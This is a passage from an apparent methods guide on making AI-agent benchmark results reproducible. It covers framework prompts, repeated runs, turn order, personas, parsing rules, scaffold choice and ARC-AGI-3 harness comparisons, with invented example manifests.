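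The instructions differed even with a shared definition, because CrewAI needed extra directives to create the agent's task. A small comparison in *Beyond Leaderboards* (Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues, 2026) also suggests that frameworks differ in how much text they send. With GPT-4o on 49 office-automation tasks, LangGraph, LlamaIndex and AutoGen averaged between 2,055 and 2,260 tokens per run. CrewAI averaged 8,942, mostly because its prompt was longer on every call. It also made slightly more changes in the connected systems, 0.7 per run compared with 0.4 or 0.5 for the others. Grynets and colleagues ran each task only once per framework and present the figures as descriptive. The difference in changes could easily be chance, but the fourfold difference in tokens probably isn't, because it comes mostly from longer prompts.

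Authors should save the complete request that the framework sends to the model, at least for the first call of each run, because a hash of their prompt file would not cover any text the framework added.

None of these three studies compares two releases of the same framework, so they don't estimate how much an upgrade can change a score, but recording the release is an easy precaution. Rasheed and colleagues locked their library versions, but their table of 22 frameworks lists repository links and GitHub stars without release numbers. Old releases can also become harder to run. Amini and colleagues mention that AutoGen is already deprecated and that its users are migrating to another Microsoft framework. Anyone repeating an AutoGen result will need to know which release to look for.

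### Repeated runs with fixed settings

Agents can behave differently from run to run even when their recorded setup stays the same. Yagubyan gave six models 19 tasks, such as finding a contact's address and sending an email, and ran each model ten times on each task at a temperature of 1.0. The simulated tools returned the same output for the same input, so any differences between runs had to come from the models' output.

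Yagubyan measured how similar the order of tool calls was in each pair of runs:

similarity = 1 − (edits needed to turn one sequence into the other) ÷ (length of the longer sequence)

The sequences of tool calls had a mean similarity of 0.87 between runs. For example, if one run searches, looks up a contact and sends an email, and another skips the lookup, the sequences differ by one edit and the longer has three calls, so their similarity is 1 − 1/3, or 0.67. The arguments that agents passed to the tools, such as search terms and dates, were less consistent, with a mean overlap of 0.69. The final replies matched word for word less than 5% of the time. When runs diverged, 60% of the first differences came in the first two steps.

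Variation in tool order was also associated with errors. Agents completed 90.2% of runs correctly where the similarity in tool order was at least 0.90, compared with 61.2% where it was lower. Part of this association comes from the scoring. A run counts as correct only if the agent calls every required tool, so skipping one lowers both similarity and correctness. Differences in tool arguments had no clear relationship with correctness.

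Yagubyan tested only one temperature, so the study can't show how much a lower one would help. Setting the temperature to 0 does not guarantee identical output. Grynets and colleagues had a model grade the same items repeatedly at temperature 0, and it changed its verdict on 16.2% of them. Grading is a different task from acting with tools, but the result is a good reason to report the number of attempts at any temperature.

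### A manifest for one agent

The manifest below covers agent A in one run of the example evaluation. The names and values are invented, and the hashes are shortened.

```json
{
  "run_id": "baseline-017",
  "agent": "A",
  "scaffold": {
    "name": "commons-agent",
    "commit": "7c1e9a4...",
    "framework": "examplegraph",
    "framework_version": "2.3.1",
    "library_versions": "sha256:b80d..."
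  },
  "system_prompt": {
    "file": "prompts/system.txt",
    "hash": "sha256:4be1...",
    "first_full_request": "requests/baseline-017-A.json"
  },
  "tools": {
    "names": ["withdraw"],
    "definitions": "tools.json",
    "hash": "sha256:e95f..."
  },
  "stopping_rule": {
    "max_turns": 4,
    "max_total_output_tokens": 4000,
    "time_limit_seconds": 600,
    "retries_per_unreadable_reply": 1,
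    "after_last_retry": "withdrawal of zero"
  },
  "environment_image": "sha256:21ac...",
  "inference": {
    "provider": "Example AI",
    "model_requested": "example-model",
    "model_returned": "example-model-2026-05-14",
    "engine": "provider API, version not disclosed",
    "temperature": 0.7,
    "other_sampling_settings": "provider defaults",
    "max_output_tokens": 500,
    "seed": null,
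    "seed_note": "provider offers no seed",
    "run_date": "2026-09-02"
  },
  "attempts": {
    "per_run": 1,
    "combined_by": "share of runs within the limit"
  }
}
```

The sampling entry is partial because the author does not know the provider's default values, which could also change. The note beside the empty seed shows that the author checked, whereas a missing line could be an oversight. The total token limit allows for four turns with one retry each, at 500 tokens per reply.

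The manifests for agents B and C should match agent A's except for the agent's name and the saved request, so that a program can compare the three files and catch accidental differences. Personas, turn order and the rules about who sees what should go in one record for the whole group. Token use, prices and counts of failed runs should also be recorded separately from the manifests.

The scaffold should write the manifest from the values it actually uses, because a file typed by hand can stop matching the code. Moghadasi and Ghaderi supply patches of about 30 lines each that do this for two open-source tools, SWE-agent and BrowserGym, and a program that checks manifests for missing fields and wrong data types. The program would accept a temperature of 999, so someone still has to check whether the values make sense.

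## Recording personas, turn order and message formats

The manifests for agents A, B and C don't state that A always acts first or that B reads A's message before choosing a withdrawal. Facts like these belong in a seven-entry interaction record for the whole group.

| Entry | What to state | Too vague to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Roles | The model, persona and position of each agent | "A mixed team of two models" |
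| Personas | Full text, layout, place in the prompt, and whether other agents can read it | "One disagreeable agent" |
| Turn order | Sequential or simultaneous; fixed, rotating or random; the actual order in each run; the rule for conflicting actions | "Agents take turns" |
| Visibility | Which messages and actions each agent receives, and when | "Agents share information" |
| History | The order, labels and layout of past turns; when and how the scaffold shortens them | "Agents receive previous messages" |
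| Unreadable replies | What the parser accepts, the number of retries, what happens after the last one, and what other agents then see | "The parser handles errors" |
| Ending | The stopping rule and what the agents know about it | "Until the agents finish" |

### Experiments on turn order

In *When Order Matters*, Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) had three agents debate multiple-choice questions. Two agents were copies of a weaker model and the third was a stronger one. Each agent spoke once per round for four rounds, and the majority answer in the last round became the group's answer. The researchers placed the stronger model either first or last and kept the models, questions and prompts the same. They repeated this with ten pairs of models on four question sets, using about 200 questions from each.

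To measure influence, they also had each model answer every question alone. Call the stronger model's solo answer a_S, the weaker model's a_W, and the group's final answer a_F. Among the questions where a_S ≠ a_W,

influence of the stronger model = (questions where a_F = a_S) ÷ (questions where a_F = a_S or a_F = a_W)

Suppose the models disagree on 100 questions, and the group's final answer is the stronger model's on 54, the weaker model's on 36 and neither's on 10. The stronger model's influence is 54 ÷ (54 + 36), or 60%.

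| Question set | Influence, stronger model first | Influence, stronger model last | Accuracy, stronger model first | Accuracy, stronger model last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 82.21% | 63.15% | 75.00% | 73.90% |
| GPQA Diamond | 74.75% | 53.63% | 60.71% | 58.59% |
| SuperGPQA | 81.06% | 45.23% | 53.95% | 49.30% |
| AQuA-RAT | 81.35% | 73.32% | 85.45% | 83.95% |
| Mean | 79.84% | 58.83% | 68.78% | 66.43% |

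When the stronger model spoke first, its influence rose by 21 percentage points on average and the group's accuracy rose by 2.3 points. Influence rose in all 40 combinations of model pair and question set, while accuracy rose in 30 and fell in eight. Accuracy changed less because influence is measured only on the questions where the models disagreed, about 45% of the total, and on some of those the weaker model was right or both were wrong.

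One transcript covers a question about what determines the dimensions of a machine key, a part that locks a wheel to a shaft. Answering alone, the stronger model correctly chose the diameter of the shaft. In the debate, it spoke after two copies of the weaker model, which had both chosen the thickness of the key. It immediately adopted their answer, and the group never returned to the correct one.

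The transcript also shows a limit of the design. The model that speaks last responds to two agents that may already agree, so some of the effect could come from conformity to a majority rather than from speaking late. Testing the stronger model in the middle position might have helped separate these explanations, but Xu and colleagues did not do this.

Two-agent debates have no such majority, but the first speaker still has an advantage. Moldovan-Mauer and Mangold (2026), in *Beyond Inefficiency*, ran thousands of debates on controversial topics in which each agent tried to convince the other. The agent that started won 58% to 69% of the time, depending on the model and the side it argued. Starting helped whether the agent argued for or against the proposal, so the result can't be explained by one side having the easier case.

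The effect of order may fade during a long interaction. In *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), Bandaru, Bindley and colleagues had three agents argue as a Republican, a Democrat and an American with no stated affiliation. Each debate had opening statements, ten rounds and closing statements, and another model scored the attitude in each statement from 1 to 7. The team ran all six speaking orders and found that order had a significant effect on mean attitudes for three of the four topics. All the agents' early statements leaned further right when the Republican spoke first and further left when the Democrat did. By the closing statements, attitudes tended to be the same whatever the speaking order. A benchmark that scored only closing statements might therefore miss an effect that is clear in the average over the whole debate.

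In their main experiments, Bandaru and colleagues always had the neutral agent speak first, then the Republican, then the Democrat. The Republican agents drifted towards the Democrats in these debates, which the team attributes to political bias in the models. The fixed order could also have contributed, but probably not much, because closing attitudes were similar across all six possible orders.

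Turn order can also affect one outcome but not another. *CalBench* (2026) measures how well agents schedule meetings and how much private information they reveal. First speakers differed from later ones on privacy, but their schedules fell short of the best possible one by almost the same amount (1.84 for first speakers and 1.86 for later ones). An author who expects turn order not to affect the main score should still record it, because someone may later use the same runs to study another outcome.

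### Speaking first and coming first in a prompt

Speaking order is easy to confuse with the order in which a prompt presents the agents' views. Xu and colleagues contrast their experiment with a 2026 study by Qian Zhang and colleagues, who reordered agents' independently produced views in the prompt and changed nothing else. Views placed later had more influence on the final answer.

Rearranging a prompt in this way changes only the order of the views, whereas changing who speaks first produces a different conversation, because later speakers have read the earlier messages when they write their own. The two effects also ran in opposite directions, with an advantage for speaking early in a conversation and for appearing late in a prompt.

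The interaction record should state the speaking order under turn order and the presentation order under history. The two usually match, because most transcripts put the first speaker's message first. But a scaffold could collect withdrawals in the order A, B, C and then present them by size, or with the most recent at the top.

### Settling simultaneous actions

Having all agents act at once removes the advantage of speaking first, but the program may still process their actions in some order. If two agents try to enter the same space, or together request more of a resource than remains, the program has to decide which actions take effect. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Action Settlement in LLM Agent Environments*, call this settlement and compare five rules for it:

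- reject every action involved in a conflict;
- carry out the actions one by one, in the order the program receives them;
- give priority to the agent with the lowest ID number;
- draw priorities at random;
- rotate priority at each step.

The team submitted the same six moves in all 720 possible orders. Carrying them out one by one led to up to six different sets of final positions. Each of the other rules gave the same positions whatever the order, as long as the priorities stayed fixed. If a program acts on replies as they arrive from a model provider, server speed could therefore determine which agent's move succeeds.

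Rejecting all conflicting actions avoids this problem but can prevent agents from making progress. In one task, six agents had to get through a doorway. When the program rejected conflicts, 31% of them reached their goals, compared with 90% under random priorities. In another task, four agents had to visit a shared central space and return. None finished when the program rejected conflicts, but all finished under each of the other rules.

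The agents in these tests followed scripts. Chen and colleagues also examined 30 earlier runs with language models, but no two agents in the usable records made valid moves to the same space, so the audit doesn't show how often settlement changes the result of a real benchmark. Conflicts are more likely in a benchmark about a shared resource because its agents compete for the same supply.

Suppose A, B and C each tried to withdraw 20 units at the same time in the example evaluation, when only 45 remained within the limit. If the program rejected conflicting requests, no agent would get anything. If it served the agents in order, A and B would get 20 each and C would get 5. If it divided the remainder equally, each would get 15. None of these rules lets the total exceed the limit, so every run would pass and any model would score 100%. The score would measure restraint only if the program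 carried out excessive requests in full or counted them as failures.

### Personas as assigned traits

Some personas assign a personality trait instead of a role or goal. Xu and colleagues tested how agreeableness affects the stronger model when it speaks last. A persona with low agreeableness raised the model's influence by 9.6 points, nearly half of the 21 points it had lost by speaking last, and raised the group's accuracy by 1.6 points. A persona with high agreeableness lowered the model's influence by 11.1 points and the group's accuracy by 5.1 points.

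The label "low agreeableness" does not adequately describe this persona, because the prompt also told the agent to "resist updating your answer unless strong counter-evidence is provided", which comes close to ordering it to keep its influence. With one pair of models, the researchers tried a shorter prompt that named the trait without specifying the behaviour. The stronger model's influence then differed by only 4 points between low and high agreeableness, averaged over the four question sets. With the longer prompt, the gap for the same pair was 18 points on MMLU-Pro and 21 on GPQA Diamond. The comparison is rough because the figures do not cover the same questions, but it suggests that the explicit instruction caused much of the larger gap.

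The checklist should also record when an agent has no persona. In this study, agents without an assigned trait received no persona text, which is different from a persona that sets every trait to neutral.

The effect of a trait also depends on the task. In *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?*, Keluskar, Bhattacharjee and Liu (2026) gave every agent in a team a persona that described it as very unkind, uncooperative and selfish, among other things. When teams of GPT-4o agents developed research ideas together, this persona reduced the milestones they completed from 10.5 to 3.5. In bargaining, the share of negotiations that ended in agreement fell from 37% to 1%. In coding, completed milestones fell only from 10.9 to 9.5, which was not statistically significant.

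Keluskar and colleagues suggest that code is less sensitive to hostile communication because it has to meet formal requirements however badly the agents get along. This is plausible, but they used only five coding tasks, and three of the four models completed fewer milestones with the hostile persona, so the test may have been too small to detect a real effect. The effect also depends on the model. Claude Sonnet 4 completed about as many research milestones with the persona as without it, but reached no agreements in bargaining.

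When the researchers replaced the hostile adjectives with a more neutral description of someone direct and sceptical of consensus, GPT-4o's research teams completed 8.9 milestones and its negotiators reached agreement 16% of the time. An author could reasonably describe either persona as "low agreeableness", so readers need the full text of the persona. They also need its layout, since Ye and colleagues found large differences between prose and bulleted versions of the same persona.

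In a small pilot, the team gave the hostile persona to just one agent and varied its position. GPT-4o's research teams completed 9.7 milestones with the hostile agent first, 4.2 with it second and 7.6 with it third. For DeepSeek V3.1, the second position was best. The pilot is too small to justify recommending a position, but it is a good reason to record which agent has which persona and its place in the turn order.

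### Visibility, history and endings

In the first round of Xu and colleagues' debates, the first agent answered without seeing any other answers, the second read one answer and the third read two. From then on, each agent read everything written so far. If all three had answered before reading each other's answers, the stronger model could have contributed its own independent answer even when it spoke last. An experiment with the same speaking order but different visibility might have found a smaller effect.

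Agents may also see each other's personas. Bandaru and colleagues found that an agent's gender affected political attitudes most when the agents knew one another's genders. For example, female Republican agents in mostly male groups took less polarised positions when they had this information.

Labels in a history can be ambiguous. The template from Xu and colleagues introduces previous replies as solutions "from other agents", although the history also contains the agent's own replies. With a saved copy of the complete request, readers could check whether an agent can tell which replies it wrote. If the scaffold shortens the history, the author should record the length at which it does so, what it drops or summarises, and whether every agent receives the same shortened version.

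The way an interaction ends can affect the agents' last statements. Bandaru and colleagues compared debates that finished with an announced closing statement with debates that finished on an ordinary round. They measured how far each agent returned to its original attitude:

R = (A_mean − A_final) ÷ (A_mean − A_first)

A_first and A_final are the attitude scores of the agent's first and last statements, and A_mean is its average score for the rounds in between. R is 1 if the agent returns fully to its opening attitude, 0 if it stays at its average, and negative if it moves further from that opening attitude.

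For Republican agents, R averaged −0.03 when the debate ended on an ordinary round and −2.18 when it ended with a closing statement. In most closing statements, the Republican agents moved further towards the Democrats. R can be very large when an agent's attitude has barely changed before its last statement, so a few debates may account for much of the −2.18 average. Even so, the record should include whether agents know that a turn is their last. In the example evaluation, an agent that knows round four is the last has no later rounds to save for.

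### Strict and lenient parsing

A strict parser rejects a faulty reply and a lenient one tries to repair it, and the choice can decide the result of a run. Suppose the limit in the example evaluation is 120 units, the first eleven withdrawals add up to 112, and agent C ends the run with this reply:

`I took 15 last time, so I will take less. withdraw({amount: 10,})`

The part in curly brackets should be JSON, a common format for structured data. It isn't valid JSON because "amount" has no quotation marks and a comma follows the 10.

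| Parser | Withdrawal | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict; the retry also fails | 0 | 112 | Within the limit |
| Lenient; adds the quotation marks and removes the comma | 10 | 122 | Over the limit |
| Lenient; takes the first number in the reply | 15 | 127 | Over the limit |

With the strict parser, this run counts as a success even though C asked for more than the group could safely take. Repairing the call recovers C's request, so the run fails. Taking the first number also fails the run, but it records a withdrawal C never asked for.

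The default action after a failed retry can bias a score in either direction. The program used by Chen and colleagues allows one repair and then has the agent do nothing, which would favour a model in a test of restraint. Ye and colleagues' experiment defaults to defection, which counts against the model.

Other agents may also respond to the default. If the history lists C's withdrawal as zero, A and B may take this as a sign of cooperation, whereas they would learn nothing about C's intentions from a note that its reply was unreadable. Because later replies may depend on the recorded withdrawals, an author can't fully correct for the choice of parser afterwards. The author could run a second parser on the saved replies and count how many results differ, but couldn't tell what the other agents would have done if they had seen different withdrawals.

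### Messaging protocols

Some agents communicate through a standard protocol. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects models to tools and data, and the Agent-to-Agent Protocol (A2A) lets agents exchange tasks and results. De Santana and Cortiz (2026), in *A Baseline Assessment for the Agentic Web Technology Stack*, compared messages in the style of each protocol with plain messages. They tested 300 web tasks with three models and four frameworks, in 10,800 runs. Another model scored how fully each final response completed its task, from 0 to 1. The table gives the mean scores for two of the frameworks.

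| Model and framework | Plain | MCP | A2A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, LangGraph | 0.780 | 0.509 | 0.676 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Semantic Kernel | 0.767 | 0.509 | 0.693 |
| Mistral-7B, LangGraph | 0.673 | 0.579 | 0.669 |
| Mistral-7B, Semantic Kernel | 0.634 | 0.642 | 0.670 |
| Llama 4 Scout, LangGraph | 0.376 | 0.314 | 0.482 |
| Llama 4 Scout, Semantic Kernel | 0.759 | 0.605 | 0.655 |

Plain messages scored highest in eight of the twelve combinations of model and framework, and A2A in the other four. For Llama 4 Scout, A2A was best in LangGraph, while plain messages were best in Semantic Kernel. A team that tested Scout in only one framework could have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other.

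These scores are weak evidence of how well the agents did the tasks. Only Qwen2.5-7B left any record of using tools, yet Mistral-7B scored above 0.6 in eleven of its twelve conditions. The tasks included adding towels to an online shopping cart, which seems impossible without tools, so the judge was probably rewarding plausible answers at least some of the time. De Santana and Cortiz tested only message formats, not complete MCP or A2A servers, so their results don't establish that MCP harms agents in general. But the differences are large enough that authors should record the message format along with the framework.

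### An interaction record for the example evaluation

This record accompanies the three agent manifests for the same run. As before, the names and values are invented.

```json
{
  "run_id": "baseline-017",
  "roles": {
    "A": {"model": "example-model-2026-05-14", "persona": "farmer"},
    "B": {"model": "example-model-2026-05-14", "persona": "farmer"},
    "C": {"model": "example-model-2026-05-14", "persona": "farmer"}
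  },
  "personas": {
    "farmer": {
      "text": "You run a small farm and need water in all four rounds.",
      "layout": "one sentence",
      "placement": "after the system prompt",
      "visible_to_other_agents": false
    }
  },
  "turn_order": {
    "mode": "sequential",
    "order_by_round": ["ABC", "ABC", "ABC", "ABC"],
    "rule": "fixed",
    "conflicting_actions": "cannot occur; one agent acts at a time",
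    "requests_over_limit": "carried out in full"
  },
  "visibility": {
    "messages": "all agents, before the next turn",
    "withdrawals": "all agents, before the next turn"
  },
  "history": {
    "layout": "chat transcript, oldest turn first",
    "labels": "agent letter; own turns marked as own",
    "shortening": "none"
  },
  "messages": {
    "protocol": "plain text with a JSON tool call",
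    "parser": "strict; valid JSON only",
    "retries": 1,
    "after_last_retry": "withdrawal of zero",
    "shown_to_other_agents_as": "withdrew 0",
    "unreadable_replies_in_this_run": 0
  },
  "ending": {
    "rule": "after four rounds",
    "early_stop": "none, even if the limit is exceeded",
    "agents_know_number_of_rounds": true,
    "last_round_announced": false
  }
}
```

The scaffold should write a new record for every run because some entries can change between runs. If the author switched to a random turn order, for example, "order_by_round" would hold the order drawn for each round. If the record contained only "random", nobody could check later whether runs that began with A ended differently from runs that began with C.

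## Using one scaffold for every model, or several

An evaluator comparing models has to decide whether to run them all in the same scaffold. Using one fixed scaffold shows which model does better under the same conditions. Giving each model the scaffold that suits it best shows what each can do with good engineering. Running every model in several scaffolds shows how much the ranking depends on the scaffold.

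Suppose the example evaluation also includes a second model and a second scaffold, which lists past withdrawals in a table and has each agent plan before it acts. The scores are invented and show the share of runs that stayed within the limit.

| Model | Original scaffold (H₁) | Planning scaffold (H₂) |
|---|---|---|
| X | 80% | 84% |
| Y | 72% | 90% |

In the original scaffold, X leads by 8 points. With each model in its better scaffold, Y leads by 6. The two models gain different amounts from the planning scaffold, which statisticians call an interaction. If B(M, H) is the score of model M in harness H, its size is

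[B(Y, H₂) − B(Y, H₁)] − [B(X, H₂) − B(X, H₁)] = 18 − 4 = 14 points

If the interaction were zero, both scaffolds would give the same gap between the models, and the evaluator could use whichever was more convenient. But interactions can be large. In Gringras's sycophancy test, splitting up the questions hurt Claude Opus 4.6 and helped Llama 4, an interaction of 35.6 points.

### The case for a unified framework

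Zhu and colleagues argue that anyone comparing models should hold the scaffold and the environment fixed because of what they call an identification problem. When two models get different scores, readers can't tell from the scores alone whether the gap comes from ability, from how well each model suits the scaffold, from changes in the environment or from the conventions of the evaluation code. The paper traces this problem through five layers.

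**Inference.** The same prompt can succeed through one provider and fail through another. Microsoft's Azure service may block a request that OpenAI's own API accepts, and the evaluation code may then record the task as failed.

With BFCL's 200-word prompt, the model must work out how to break down a task, whereas the 2,000-word smolagents prompt instructs it to survey the known and missing facts and then write a plan. A paper that reports scores from both prompts as the model's tool-use ability credits the model with planning that the longer prompt supplied.

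**Memory.** smolagents labels errors from failed tool calls in the history, while τ-bench and BFCL include them as ordinary text. Zhu and colleagues expect models to recover more often with the labels, which is plausible, but they did not measure it.

Providers accept different tool definitions. For example, OpenAI's API rejects the parameter type `dict[str, Any]`, while Google's software accepts `dict`. Researchers who test models from both have to rewrite the tool for one provider or simplify it for both.

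**Environment.** Zhu and colleagues ran one agent on three of BFCL's web-search tasks, using the live web and then saved copies of the relevant pages. The agent solved none of the tasks on the live web and all three with the saved pages. One task asked for the richest billionaire, as of April 2025, from the country that produces the most expensive tea. With the saved pages, the agent correctly answered Zhang Yiming. On the live web, the search engine returned an outdated sentence from Wikipedia, and the agent answered Zhong Shanshan. In another task, the live school website that held the answer blocked every request. The three tasks were hand-picked as illustrations, so they don't show how often live pages distort scores.

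The proposed remedy is to standardize mechanisms and let benchmark authors choose the task content. They would supply the instructions, the tools and an environment that always resets to the same state. The framework would determine how to query the model, lay out the history and parse tool calls. The example evaluation's limit, number of rounds and turn order would count as content, and its history layout, parser and retry rule as mechanism.

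The scaffold can be hard to separate from the task. In BFCL, the short prompt is arguably part of the task, because the developers deliberately avoided elaborate prompts to test models with little help. Zhu and colleagues recommend smolagents as the reference scaffold and want developers to rebuild existing benchmarks in a shared scaffold. Rebuilding BFCL with the full smolagents prompt would give models the planning help that BFCL's developers withheld.

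Zhu and colleagues would publish the framework as a numbered specification, with public proposals and comment periods for each revision. Every score would carry the version number, and nobody would directly compare scores across versions. MLPerf, a set of hardware benchmarks, already works this way. Versioning would let the specification keep up with new techniques, but after each release, older models would have no comparable scores until someone reran them, and providers may have withdrawn some of those models by then. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that no organisation has the authority to issue such a standard.

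One of their recommendations undermines the rest. They would let researchers compare scores from custom scaffolds directly if the scaffolds share an inference interface, a way of dispatching tool calls and a representation of memory. This list omits the system prompt, even though their example is a pair of prompts that differ tenfold in length.

### Objections to a shared scaffold

Zhu and colleagues answer six objections, and several of the replies are convincing. Fixing the scaffold during an evaluation does not stop developers from improving the scaffolds in their products. The Model Context Protocol standardises tool access but not prompts or memory. A shared scaffold is also practical, since the Holistic Agent Leaderboard has already run several models in one based on smolagents.

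Their reply is weaker on whether a shared scaffold might suit one developer's models better than another's. They reject Codex and Claude Code as shared scaffolds because each vendor tunes its product for its own model, so a rival model's score would reflect how well it works with a scaffold designed for another model. This is a good reason to avoid Codex, but it also applies, to a lesser degree, to smolagents. Zhu and colleagues compare a fixed scaffold to a wind tunnel, in which engineers test two aircraft wings in the same flow of air. The analogy is imperfect because developers train models with particular ways of handling history and tool calls, which may match one scaffold better than another. Fixing the scaffold keeps differences between scaffolds out of the comparison, but it doesn't remove the interaction between model and scaffold.

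A shared scaffold may not handle every model the same way. For example, smolagents uses the provider's own format for tool calls when the model supports it, and otherwise extracts JSON from the model's text. Two models run with the same release of smolagents can therefore use different message formats.

A shared scaffold may also understate what a deployed product can do. The closest objection that Zhu and colleagues answer is that a sandbox that always behaves the same way is less realistic than the changing world in which products work. They accept this loss of realism and compare a controlled evaluation to a written exam, adding that a candidate who fails is unlikely to succeed in practice. A result from ARC-AGI-3 casts doubt on whether this is also true of a model that fails in a shared scaffold. The benchmark consists of unfamiliar puzzle games with no instructions, and agents score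 higher if they finish levels in fewer actions. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games in the official harness and 38.3% after OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in ChatGPT and Codex.

The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, though the model could still see its past moves and brief notes. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. OpenAI's version kept the reasoning and, instead of dropping messages, used compaction, which summarises a conversation when it grows too long. OpenAI published one score for the two changes combined, so the contribution of each is unknown.

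OpenAI recommends that people comparing models use the settings it deploys. The company has an obvious interest in this, and the advice doesn't cover how to treat a competitor whose API manages reasoning differently. Even so, the experiment is good evidence that a model can fail an evaluation because the scaffold leaves out information the model would have in normal use.

### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

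ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the benchmark, tested OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, on two harnesses. Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness and 99.9% on the Provider Adapter harness (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published on 3 September 2026).

The Standard harness gives every provider's model the same minimal interface, and the model selects which visible notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the provider designed. For Astra, it preserved the model's hidden reasoning between requests and used compaction for long conversations. ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much reasoning the model does before it replies.

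| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The two headline figures come from different effort levels, 62.7% from max and 99.9% from high. At the same effort level, the harnesses differed by 36 to 81 points. Changing the reasoning effort changed the score by up to 45 points on the Standard harness but only 3 on the Provider Adapter harness, where there was little room left to improve. ARC Prize bases each score on a single run, so the difference between 98.4% and 99.9% may be due to chance.

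ARC Prize treats the Standard result as the "apples-to-apples" comparison across providers. The Provider Adapter result measures how well a model performs with the context-management features its provider built for it. ARC Prize now reports both and labels each.

Its original reason for using one plain harness, The Decoder reported, was to measure the model and not the human ingenuity in a custom scaffold. In tests with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% with a hand-crafted harness on a game the harness's builders knew, but 0% on an unfamiliar game. The Provider Adapter harness is less open to this objection because it relies on general features instead of strategies for particular games. Noqta reports that François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI benchmarks, would similarly prohibit harnesses made to solve the benchmark but allow general API settings that are available to all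 users.

The Provider Adapter result doesn't establish the best a model can do across all scaffolds. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* mentions an Nvidia harness that raised another model, Claude Opus 5, from a score of 30.2% to completing every level. In practice, the "best scaffold" is the best one found so far, which depends on how hard people searched.

OpenAI's launch announcement began by stating that Astra had reached the benchmark's ceiling with 99.9%, but that sentence didn't name the harness. Press reports then compared that figure with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW admits it made this comparison in its own launch coverage. The figures differ by 92.1 points, but on the Standard harness Astra scored 62.7%, an improvement of 54.9 points over Sol. The other 37.2 points came from changing the harness and the effort level for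 Astra alone. A Provider Adapter score for Sol on the same games would allow a second fair comparison. OpenAI's 38.3% can't be used for this because it comes from the public games, while the other three figures come from a set that ARC Prize keeps unpublished.

Comparisons between models and people also need to name the harness the model used. ARC Prize found that Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels when it ran with the Provider Adapter harness.

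Publishing only the 62.7% score would have misled readers in the other direction. A company deciding whether to use Astra for long interactive tasks would not have learned that API features available to any developer raised the score to nearly 100%. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026) gives both results in its headline.

Later results show that the harness can change the apparent gap between two models without changing their order. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports ARC Prize's December figures for three newer models.

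| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | Not given |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Astra leads Argon by 20.5 points on the Standard harness and by 2.5 on the Provider Adapter harness. The smaller gap may understate the difference between the two models, because scores can't exceed 100%. Fable leads on the Standard harness, but its Provider Adapter score is missing, so it's unclear whether it would also lead when each model uses its own provider's features.

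### What to disclose under each option

All three options require the agent manifests and interaction records for every scaffold involved. The table lists what else an author should state.

| Option | What to disclose | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed scaffold | Its version; who built it and which models they tested it on; features it turns off; any differences in how it treats each model | "X scored higher than Y in this scaffold" |
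| Best scaffold for each model | Every scaffold used; how many versions the author tried for each model; the time and money spent on each; the tasks used for tuning | "X with scaffold P scored higher than Y with scaffold Q" |
| Several scaffolds for every model | How the author chose them; the score for every combination; the reason for any missing combination | "X ranked above Y in four of five scaffolds" |

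Readers should know if a fixed scaffold was developed with one company's models, because its builders are most likely to notice and fix problems that affect the models they use themselves. The list of disabled features should also state whether the scaffold discards a model's reasoning, since OpenAI's experiment suggests that this can have a large effect.

When each model gets its own scaffold, unequal effort can decide the ranking. An author who tries twenty prompts for one model and two for another gives the first a better chance of a high score. Reporting the score that made a scaffold the winner also biases the result upward. Suppose a model stays within the limit in 80% of runs whichever scaffold it uses, and the author tests five scaffolds with 30 runs each. By chance alone, the highest of the five scores will average about 88%. The author can avoid this bias by using one set of runs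 to choose the scaffold and a new set to measure the reported score. If the benchmark has many tasks, the new runs should use tasks that weren't used for tuning, because a scaffold can fit particular tasks as closely as the hand-crafted harness fitted its one game.

When models are tested in several scaffolds, averaging each model's scores can hide a change in ranking between scaffolds. In the invented example, X averages 82% and Y averages 81%, which looks like a tie, although each model clearly leads in one of the two scaffolds. The author should therefore publish each model's score in each scaffold alongside any average.

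## Deciding which parameters to vary

Running a model in two complete scaffolds can show that its score depends on the scaffold, but not which setting is responsible, because scaffolds usually differ in many settings. To find out, an author has to change one setting at a time and keep the rest at baseline. Trying one alternative for each of the six parameters takes seven conditions including the baseline, or 210 runs at 30 runs each, compared with 1,920 for every combination. The smaller design misses effects that appear only when two settings change together. Authors still have to choose which settings to vary, because a single parameter such as the system prompt contains dozens of them.

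The choice of which parameters to vary should start from the claim. The author writes the claim down, lists the settings it might depend on, and sorts the possible changes into two kinds. A representation change presents the same information differently, such as putting a persona in a table instead of a sentence. A design change alters what the agents are told or the rules they act under, such as hiding the other agents' withdrawals. The author then decides whether the claim should still hold under each change. For example, "This model stays within a shared limit" should hold whether the persona is a sentence or a table, so the author should test both. The claim need not hold for agents that can't see one another's withdrawals, and an author who doesn't want to test that case can restrict the claim to agents that can see them.

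### Sorting changes with TRAILS

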